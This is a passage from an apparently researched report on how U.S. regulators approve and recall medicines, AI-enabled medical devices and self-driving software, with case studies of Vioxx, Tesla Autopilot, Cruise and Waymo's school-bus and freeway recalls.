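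## Medicines and medical devices: approval first, surveillance added, 1962 to 2026

Unlike car safety law, American drug law starts with premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could begin selling it if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for better safety evidence and never approved the drug.

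Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. According to FDA's history of the law, a company now had to prove that its drug was safe and also supply substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it was effective. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. Makers also had to report serious side effects after sale, an early form of post-market surveillance.

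A company today tests a compound in animals, then in a few dozen volunteers, then in a few hundred patients. It finishes with the pivotal trials, on which approval depends. These usually assign patients at random to either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. FDA's reviewers examine the results, weigh the benefits against the risks and approve the wording of the label.

FDA also applied the new test to the drugs it had let through between 1938 and 1962. It judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Injury reports would probably never have identified them, since patients have little to report when a drug is ineffective but harmless.

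### Why trials miss rare and delayed harms

The Hospitalist reported that most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Such trials are often enough to show that a drug works, but they include too few people to reveal an uncommon danger.

Suppose that a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of n patients includes at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which gives these results:

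| Patients taking the drug | Chance of seeing at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A single case may not prove that a drug caused an illness, because people also fall ill for other reasons. If one person in 10,000 would develop the illness without the drug and the drug doubles that risk, a trial needs about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one person in 100 would develop it without the drug, the trial needs about 2,300 in each group.

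Doctors have difficulty noticing when a drug modestly increases the risk of a common disease. A physician who sees liver failure in a healthy young patient will suspect a new drug, but one who sees a heart attack in a 65-year-old has no particular reason to. A trial is better at detecting such an increase, but a six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

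Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, increased the risk of heart attacks, which were already common. Merck designed it to avoid the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, based on trials in which about 5,000 patients had taken it. The trials showed no clear excess of heart attacks.

Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. The Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach problems, but it had 20 heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group. The journal article published in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20.

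The trial had no placebo group, so the gap could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but for that to be true, naproxen had to prevent about four heart attacks in five. That was a much larger effect than aspirin's, and nobody had shown that naproxen protected the heart at all. FDA could not order Merck to run a trial to settle the question, and it had to negotiate over the label. The heart attack data did not appear on the label until April 2002, nearly two years after FDA learned of them.

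The evidence that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from a trial of a different use for the drug, preventing growths in the colon that can lead to colorectal cancer. Merck gave 2,586 patients either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval.

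Four months later David Graham, an FDA researcher, published an estimate of the damage with Campen and other colleagues in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). Their nested case-control study used the records of a large Californian health insurer, which covered 1.4 million people, according to The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*. They identified painkiller users who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, matched each with similar users who had not, and compared the drugs each group had taken. The risk was 34% higher with Vioxx and 14% higher with naproxen than in the comparison group. The naproxen result is hard to reconcile with Merck's theory that naproxen protected the heart.

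Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They calculated this range by applying the larger increases in risk seen in Merck's own trials, rather than the 34%, to the normal rate of heart disease and the roughly 107 million prescriptions that American pharmacies had filled. The Manila Times (2005) added that, according to a separate study, many of the victims may not have needed Vioxx.

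The range could be too high or too low. If each prescription lasted a month, Americans took Vioxx for about nine million patient-years, and the excess rate in the colon trial would imply about 64,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and clots. Ordinary patients were often older and sicker than those in the trial, and some took higher doses, which would raise the number. But Merck maintained that the danger began only after 18 months of use, which would make the number much smaller, because many people took the drug briefly. Other researchers later disputed Merck's claim. Tens of thousands of cases seems a reasonable estimate.

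The insurer's records ran from January 1999 to December 2001, so much of the evidence existed almost three years before the withdrawal, but no law required anyone to look for it.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007, largely in response to Vioxx. The Act did not change the test for approval, but it strengthened FDA's powers after approval.

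Since 2007, the agency has been able to require a company to study a serious risk after approval. Before then, it could do so only in special cases, such as drugs approved early on provisional evidence, and otherwise relied on companies' promises. It must choose the least burdensome method that will work, so it can demand a new study only if existing reports and databases cannot answer the question, and a clinical trial only if a study of patient records would not be enough.

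FDA can also order a change to the label. Once it notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label doesn't need to change. The two sides then normally have another 30 days to discuss the response, after which the agency can issue an order. On that timetable, the negotiation over the Vioxx label would have lasted about three months.

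For drugs that are valuable but dangerous, FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme that controls how doctors and pharmacies supply the medicine. Thalidomide, for example, has been sold in American pharmacies since 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against a blood cancer. Only certified prescribers and pharmacies may supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. A company that breaks these rules on studies, labels or risk programmes can be fined up to $10 million in a single proceeding.

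### Waiting for reports and searching for harm

FDA had long relied on passive surveillance, in which doctors and patients may report suspected side effects and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. This costs little, covers every drug, and works well for rare and striking injuries. But most side effects go unreported, and the agency does not know how many people took the drug without trouble, so it cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs.

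In active surveillance, the regulator searches the records of a known population. The 2007 Act required FDA to build a system with access to data on 100 million patients by 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, is a network of health insurers and hospital groups that keep their own patient records in a common format. To investigate a question, FDA sends each of them the same program, which might count heart attacks among new users of two rival painkillers. They run it on their own machines and return only the totals.

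The anticoagulant Pradaxa showed why regulators can't judge a drug's risk from the number of reports alone. After its launch in 2010, FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the old drug it was replacing. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they seldom reported it. When the agency used Sentinel's pilot system to compare new users of the two drugs, it found bleeding was no more common with Pradaxa.

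Sentinel's insurance records show what a doctor diagnosed and what a pharmacy dispensed, but often not whether the patient smoked, bought aspirin over the counter or got the new drug because the old one had failed. Unrecorded differences between patients can produce a false association between a drug and a harm, or hide a real one. A new medicine may also have too few users for a useful comparison in its first year or two, when a warning would do the most good.

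### How often approved drugs turn out to have problems

Downing and colleagues studied safety problems that emerged after approval by following the 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one significant safety event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety communications to doctors and the public, and three withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

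Only three of the 222 drugs proved too dangerous to keep on sale, so the approval test seems to have served its main purpose. In most of the other safety events, FDA learned how to use a drug more safely, but only after people had been taking it for years. The number of safety events also depends on how closely the agency looks for them, so a period with few could mean that the drugs were safe or that surveillance was poor.

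More recent figures for cancer drugs appear worse. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while trials continue to establish whether patients benefit. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined the 52 new cancer drugs that entered the market this way from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them (69%), at a median of 2.2 years after approval.

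But that total includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, therefore had one of these events, compared with 32% over a longer period in the older study.

Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety problems were identified more often when FDA had told the company to analyse safety in its follow-up trials (12 of 13 cases) than when it had not (24 of 39). They suggest that active checking finds more harm, but FDA may have asked for the analysis because it already suspected those drugs.

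FDA now routinely approves drugs while leaving some questions for later studies. Of the 110 drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one required follow-up study and 61 with at least one that the company had merely promised, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Many such studies finish late. Of the roughly 600 that FDA required or companies promised in 2009 and 2010, about a fifth had not begun five or six years later, and a little over half were complete. Of the 52 cancer drugs that began with provisional approval, 33 had received full approval by April 2025 and 11 had lost their approval. The other eight were still on provisional approval at least four years after they went on sale.

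Delay matters because a provisional approval is hard to undo. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results from the follow-up trial did not come until 2019, and they showed no benefit. The company contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on sale until April 2023. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw such drugs and let it require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval.

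### What FDA can order back and what it can only ask for

The 2007 law did not let FDA order recalls of ordinary medicines, and the agency still cannot. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* lists the products whose recall it could order as of 2021, and Congress extended that power to cosmetics in 2022.

| Product | FDA's recall power |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
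| Biological products, such as vaccines and insulin | Can order a recall of a batch that presents an imminent or substantial hazard |
| Human cells and tissues for transplant | Can order a recall over infection or breaches of the rules against it |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | Can order sellers to stop distribution, then extend the order to a recall |
| Food, tobacco and cosmetics | Can order a recall, under a separate test for each |
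| Infant formula and electronic products that emit radiation | The law itself obliges the maker to act once there is a qualifying risk or defect |
| All other human medicines, and other animal drugs | Can only ask |

Vioxx belongs in the last row. FDA could not have ordered Merck to recall it in 2004 and could not do so today.

When a company refuses a recall request, FDA can ask a court to seize the product. It can also move to withdraw approval, but must first offer the company a hearing unless the government declares an imminent hazard. FDA's budget proposals for 2025 said that the great majority of companies agree when asked, but that some delay for a long time or refuse. At a House hearing, Representative Frank Pallone raised the case of contaminated eye drops from India that had damaged patients' sight. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then FDA's head of drugs, called it a very egregious example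 and said "we cannot require a manufacturer to recall the drug promptly". Her testimony was quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for domestic manufacturing.

In those proposals, FDA asked Congress for a general power to recall drugs, which it lacks. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists 27 changes that the agency wants, and that power is no longer among them. The closest proposal would let FDA remove products whose makers fail to report where their active ingredients come from. In March 2026 a member of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, which would extend the recall rules for controlled substances to all drugs. The bill went to committee.

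This gap does less damage than a similar one would in car safety. A defective car stays on the road for a decade, but patients finish a packet of pills within weeks and need a pharmacist to supply the next one. In the formula for harm from a defect, L, which is how long people keep using the product, is therefore short, so stopping the supply prevents most of the later harm even if nobody returns any tablets. Speed matters more than returns, and so does reaching the people who already have the product when it is as dangerous as the eye drops. FDA puts such cases in Class I, its most serious category, and these recalls generally extend to consumers. Class II recalls usually stop at shops and Class III recalls at wholesalers, and patients can generally keep taking the medicine.

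FDA does have the power to order recalls of medical devices, but it has used it only four times in decades, according to *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*, an article by the consumer group CSPI about a Government Accountability Office audit. This does not necessarily mean enforcement is weak, since the threat of an order can be enough to make a company act. Mettler, in *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*, explains that FDA always gives a company the chance to recall a product itself before ordering it to.

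GAO's audit also found that many voluntary recalls stay open longer than FDA's three-month target. FDA closes a recall once it confirms that the maker has done everything reasonable to remove or correct the device. GAO recommended that FDA plan its staffing and consider whether it needs more authority over how companies carry out recalls. FDA Law Blog's *Recalls* (2025) notes that the audit covered 2020 to 2024, before large staff cuts in 2025.

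### AI devices and clearance by resemblance

Congress extended premarket control to medical devices in 1976, but most of them face an easier test than drugs. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. FDA reserves full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, for the riskiest devices. New kinds of device that pose less risk can take an intermediate route.

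Nearly all medical devices that contain AI have come through 510(k). By 2026 there were 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A typical one marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had reported a study of clinical performance for only half of the devices at authorisation, and that 2% of those studies were randomised trials. For a quarter of the devices, the documents stated that no such study had been done.

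Two groups of researchers have studied whether this thin evidence leads to recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

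The early recalls involved a small number of devices, some of which were recalled several times. About 97% of devices got through their first year without a recall. The result for public companies may partly reflect sales, since users have more chances to find a fault in a device used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in ten hospitals. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure for quick launches as another possible cause, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

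Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give reason for more caution about the missing studies. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in their sample, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other device features, however, they estimated that a typical device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

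Hardware made more difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have little to do with the AI. The low figure for software-only devices may also be misleading, because a company can correct a program with an update that nobody labels a recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture such updates. Neither study shows that a clinical trial before sale would have prevented any particular recall, though both fit the view that 510(k) lets some early failures through.

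### Approving future updates in advance

Neither the 510(k) process nor premarket approval suits software that its maker wants to improve after release. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new clearance. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering questions. A company that retrains its model four times a year could spend most of the year waiting.

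In December 2022 Congress approved an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then release, without a new application, any update that follows the plan. FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices at the end of 2024, and TechTarget notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding. Plans are optional, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may need a new clearance.

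In a hypothetical case, a company applies to sell software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It has trained the program on images from three brands of X-ray machine and expects to add others.

1. The company lists the changes it wants to make. It will retrain the model on images from new brands of machine and adjust the threshold at which the program raises an alert. It may not use the plan to start diagnosing pneumonia, because that would change the purpose of the device.
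2. It writes a protocol for making and testing each change. The protocol specifies where new images will come from, how the company will retrain the model, and which images it will set aside for testing. It also fixes the pass mark: the new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs, must not raise more false alarms than the current version, and must do about equally well for men and women and for different age groups.
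3. It assesses what could go wrong, including the combined effect of several changes. Retraining on new machines, for example, might make the program worse on the old ones, so the protocol must test both.
4. FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application and can ask for tighter limits. If it clears the device, it authorises the plan as well.
5. A year later the company retrains the model on a fourth brand of machine. If the new version passes every test, the company records the results, updates the instructions and tells users what has changed. If it fails one, the company cannot release it under the plan.
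6. The company monitors the new version in use and can roll it back if performance drops. If it later wants to detect pneumonia or lower the pass mark, it needs FDA's permission.

The plan combines upfront approval with correction after release. FDA decides before release which updates are acceptable, and within those limits the maker certifies its own work, as a carmaker does. In the formula, this can reduce R, the time between finding a defect and delivering the remedy. If hospitals report that the program misses collapsed lungs in images from a new machine, the company can retrain the program, test it and release the correction without waiting for another clearance. It must still report to FDA a correction made to reduce a risk to health.

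A plan does not shorten D, the time it takes to notice the defect. Its tests are only as good as the images set aside for them, which may come to differ from those that hospitals take. To limit cumulative drift, the law requires a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with the device to use the version FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under the plan. The law also lets FDA require a maker to notify the agency if an updated device does not work as intended.

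Such a plan works best for a device with a narrow task, where the maker can predict the changes it will want and measure whether each one succeeded. A company can count how many collapsed lungs its software finds, but it would find it much harder to set a passing score for a program that answers any medical question a patient asks.

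## Recalls of driving software, 2021 to 2026

An American carmaker can rewrite the software that steers its cars and send it to customers without showing it to any federal agency. The FDA reviews plans for updating some medical devices, but nobody does the same for cars, and no federal standard tests how well the software drives. The brake standard, for example, sets the distance in which a car must stop. According to the law firm Covington (2026), when NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to adapt that standard to cars without pedals, it said that whether the software brakes at the right moment was "an independent question".

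A standard for driving software would be hard to write. Under the Chrysler ruling of 1972, a test must be repeatable. That is easy when measuring stopping distance, but driving software has to handle children, roadworks and police officers in combinations that nobody can list, and a maker could tune it to pass any fixed set of scenarios. NHTSA therefore relies mainly on compulsory crash reports and its power over defects, both of which apply once the cars are on the road.

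Driving software comes in two main kinds. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human supervises. An automated driving system does all the driving within set areas and conditions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest American fleet of cars with such a system.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA collects the crash reports under its Standing General Order, which it issued in June 2021 to carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. A company must report a qualifying crash if the software was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or set off an airbag. In 2025 NHTSA extended this to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, changes that Covington calls modest.

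The reports lead to investigations. One from Waymo prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry in January 2026, after a robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). In May the agency opened another into Avride, a robotaxi partner of Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

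But the order covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing may not appear in the data. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars have driven, so the reports, like those the FDA receives about side effects, do not give a rate.

### Why a software update counts as a recall

In September 2021 Tesla released an over-the-air update that helped Autopilot recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles at night. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In October the agency asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall. It pointed out that a maker must file one whenever it corrects a safety defect, even through a software update.

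A recall filing has practical effects even when the car never leaves the owner's drive. The maker has to describe the defect publicly, explain when and how it learned of the defect, and identify the affected vehicles. NHTSA can then open a recall query, an investigation of whether the remedy was adequate. Without a filing, a maker could quietly correct a dangerous fault, and outsiders would have no reason to check whether it came back.

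Updates can also create defects. Later in October 2021, Tesla released a test version of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system, that made some cars brake when no collision was imminent. The company rolled it back within about a day and then filed a recall for 11,704 cars.

Over-the-air updates remove most of the difficulty of reaching owners. Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 covered 2,031,220 cars, and by January 2026 the company had updated 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8%, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate for all American vehicle recalls that began in 2024 was 73.4%. Workshop repairs would have cost about $200 million at NHTSA's figure of $100 per vehicle, whereas sending an update to each car costs very little once engineers have written it.

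A high completion rate is worth less if the remedy does not work. The earlier formula for the harm from a defect assumed that every remedy was fully effective. If the remedy removes only a share e of the danger, the formula becomes:

H = hN[(D + R) + (1 − ce)L]

In the earlier illustrative example, a recall that put a perfect new part in 67% of cars left 135 injuries. With the same figures, an update that reaches 98.8% of cars but removes only half the danger leaves about 188. For driving software, the main concern is therefore e, the share of the danger that the fix removes, which is much harder to measure than c, the share of cars it reaches.

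### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout, but many did not. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla filed the December 2023 recall after discussions with the agency. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

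NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy as it closed the investigation. It had analysed 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. In five, the driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. At its test centre, NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and compared cars with and without the update. It found no difference in when the warnings began.

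The agency also asked whether the remedy would last. Owners had to opt in to one part of it and could easily reverse that choice, and Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the attention checks. A maker can alter a software remedy at any time, whereas a replaced airbag stays in the car. More than a year after opening the query, NHTSA had not ruled on whether the update was adequate.

Full Self-Driving also handles junctions and traffic lights, though the driver still has to supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars with the system after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a wider inquiry into 2.88 million cars over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes the car had entered a junction on a red light. The 2025 inquiry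 began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation, which can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told police that an automated driving assistance system had been in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). By October NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's own robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, were speeding in school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

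NHTSA also closed a case in Tesla's favour in April 2026, after Tesla updated its software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency had investigated a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely in car parks and found about 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries.

### Cruise and the California permit

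On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then steered it towards the kerb, as it would after a minor collision, dragging her about 20 feet.

Operators of driverless cars in California need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend them immediately if it considers the cars unsafe. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. It did not file a recall until 7 November, when it changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after such a crash.

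Cruise's recall corrected a single manoeuvre, whereas the suspension took its cars off the road while officials considered what else might be wrong and whether they could believe the company. NHTSA could not impose a similar suspension because it does not issue operating permits, and it normally has to establish a specific defect before it can order a remedy. Cruise's first crash reports to the agency had also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

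### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, apparently without making cars pass stopped school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past it. Waymo explained this in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

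| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August version across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue an urgent correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
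| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to file one |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into the remedy |

NHTSA learned from a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus and past children who were getting off. The agency relied on the media because no car had hit anything and the Standing General Order did not apply. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

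Waymo corrected its whole fleet 56 days after the first known case, whereas General Motors took more than twelve years to start recalling its ignition switch. Waymo owned every car, so it did not have to send letters to owners or persuade them to act.

The Austin school district then wrote to Waymo. According to The Robot Report, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road, and five had come after Waymo assured it that an update would solve the problem. The update took almost two weeks to reach all the cars, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not have it yet. That cannot explain another violation on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* also covered. The district asked Waymo to stop running cars when children were travelling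 to and from school, and the company refused.

On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished the update a week earlier without filing one. When it announced the recall in December, it said it believed the update had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), which is a weaker claim than saying the cars now stopped for school buses.

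The recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the remedy. The agency will examine what caused the incidents and has not yet found the remedy inadequate.

The incidents after the update are weaker evidence against it than they look, because they were counted over a longer period. The update was finished only nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software, and the query came almost a year later. If NHTSA had found equal numbers before and after the update, the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. The fleet also grew during that year, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Waymo says it has had no citation over a school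 bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. The update probably reduced the danger without removing it.

### Operating limits as a remedy

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo had no software correction ready, but that same day it used new maps and weather controls to keep its cars out of places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these limits as an interim remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the limits but marked the final remedy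 as not supplied and told Waymo to send an amended report.

An operating limit can reduce R in the formula to less than a day. It also works even if nobody has corrected the software, because a car that never goes near a flood cannot drive into it. But the limit makes the service worse, which gives the company a reason to lift the limit as soon as it thinks the software is ready.

Waymo used the same approach on freeways. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restriction. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871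 vehicles.

Despite the remedy, Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

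Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned driving near closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a final remedy. The other concerned responding to officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

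In June, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return. The California ban, however, will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Now that the recall has failed, the state in effect requires Waymo to get approval before its cars can use freeways again. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right on freeways, some of the passengers who switch to ordinary taxis because of the ban will be less safe.

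### How to show that a remedy works

A mechanic can inspect a new airbag inflator, but engineers have to test the car to confirm a correction to modern driving software. Much of the software's behaviour comes from training on recorded data, so they cannot confirm that the correction works just by reading the code.

Developers can test a new version of driving software by replaying recorded encounters with school buses in a simulator, staging others on a closed track, and then releasing the software to a few cars at a time. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every such test, the measures used and the results. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

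Rare failures are as hard to detect here as rare side effects are in a drug trial. If the software wrongly passes a bus in a fraction r of encounters, the chance of seeing no violation drops below 5% only after about 3/r encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a new version has cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 encounters to less than 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A large fleet might manage that in a school year.

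Showing that the update has made nothing else worse is much harder, particularly for deaths. To show with the same confidence that a new version is safer than the 2015 American average of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 265 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, this would take two and a half years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

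Companies therefore use substitute measures such as minor crashes, hard braking and simulated collisions, which are common enough to compare after a few weeks. These help only if they rise and fall with serious harm. A simulator may also reproduce a school bus accurately but not how a frightened child reacts to a car that keeps moving.

The school bus defect began as this kind of side effect. Waymo changed how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the change disrupted a feature for giving way that had apparently worked before. Waymo's checks before release missed the problem, even though school buses are an obvious hazard to test for. A regulator that checks only whether a remedy corrects the original fault would also miss side effects like this.

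### Approval in Europe and China

The European Union requires type approval for automated driving features. Since July 2024, the maker of every new car must also have an audited system for managing software updates, and it needs the approval authority's agreement before releasing an update that affects an approved feature.

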